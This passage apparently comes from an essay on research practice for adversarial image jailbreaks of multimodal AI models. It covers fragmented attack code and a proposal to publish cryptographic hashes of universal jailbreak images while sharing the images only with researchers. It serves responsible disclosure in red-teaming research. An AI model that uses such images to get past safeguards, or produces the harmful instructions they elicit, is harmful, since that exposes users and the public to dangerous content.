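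It is doubtful that they will. Beyer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the toolkit, note that many researchers still write their own code for each new attack. They blame frameworks that are inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and that may not be maintained because academic careers do little to reward that work. A common format for results may be easier to adopt than common attack code, because researchers can export their data to it after the experiment.

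### Whether to publish the attack images

Publishing everything would mean publishing the attack images, and anyone who can upload a picture can use a universal jailbreak image. If researchers withhold the image, others can't confirm that it transfers or try it on new models. They can repeat the optimisation, but this produces a different image, which may transfer more or less well.

The case for withholding an adversarial image is weak if the image works only on its open-weight surrogate, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can make another. The case is much stronger if the image jailbreaks many deployed models. Publishing the code weakens the case, though a finished image would still help people who lack the hardware or skill to make one. Nie and colleagues, who link to their code, say that public examples should explain how models fail and that people should attack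 only systems they have permission to test.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the result for every request along with a cryptographic hash of each image file, and to share the images with other researchers who ask for them. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it doesn't reveal the picture. Anyone who receives the image can recalculate the code and confirm that it is the file used for the published results. The same arrangement suits raw responses that contain harmful instructions, which can be more dangerous than the image that produced them.
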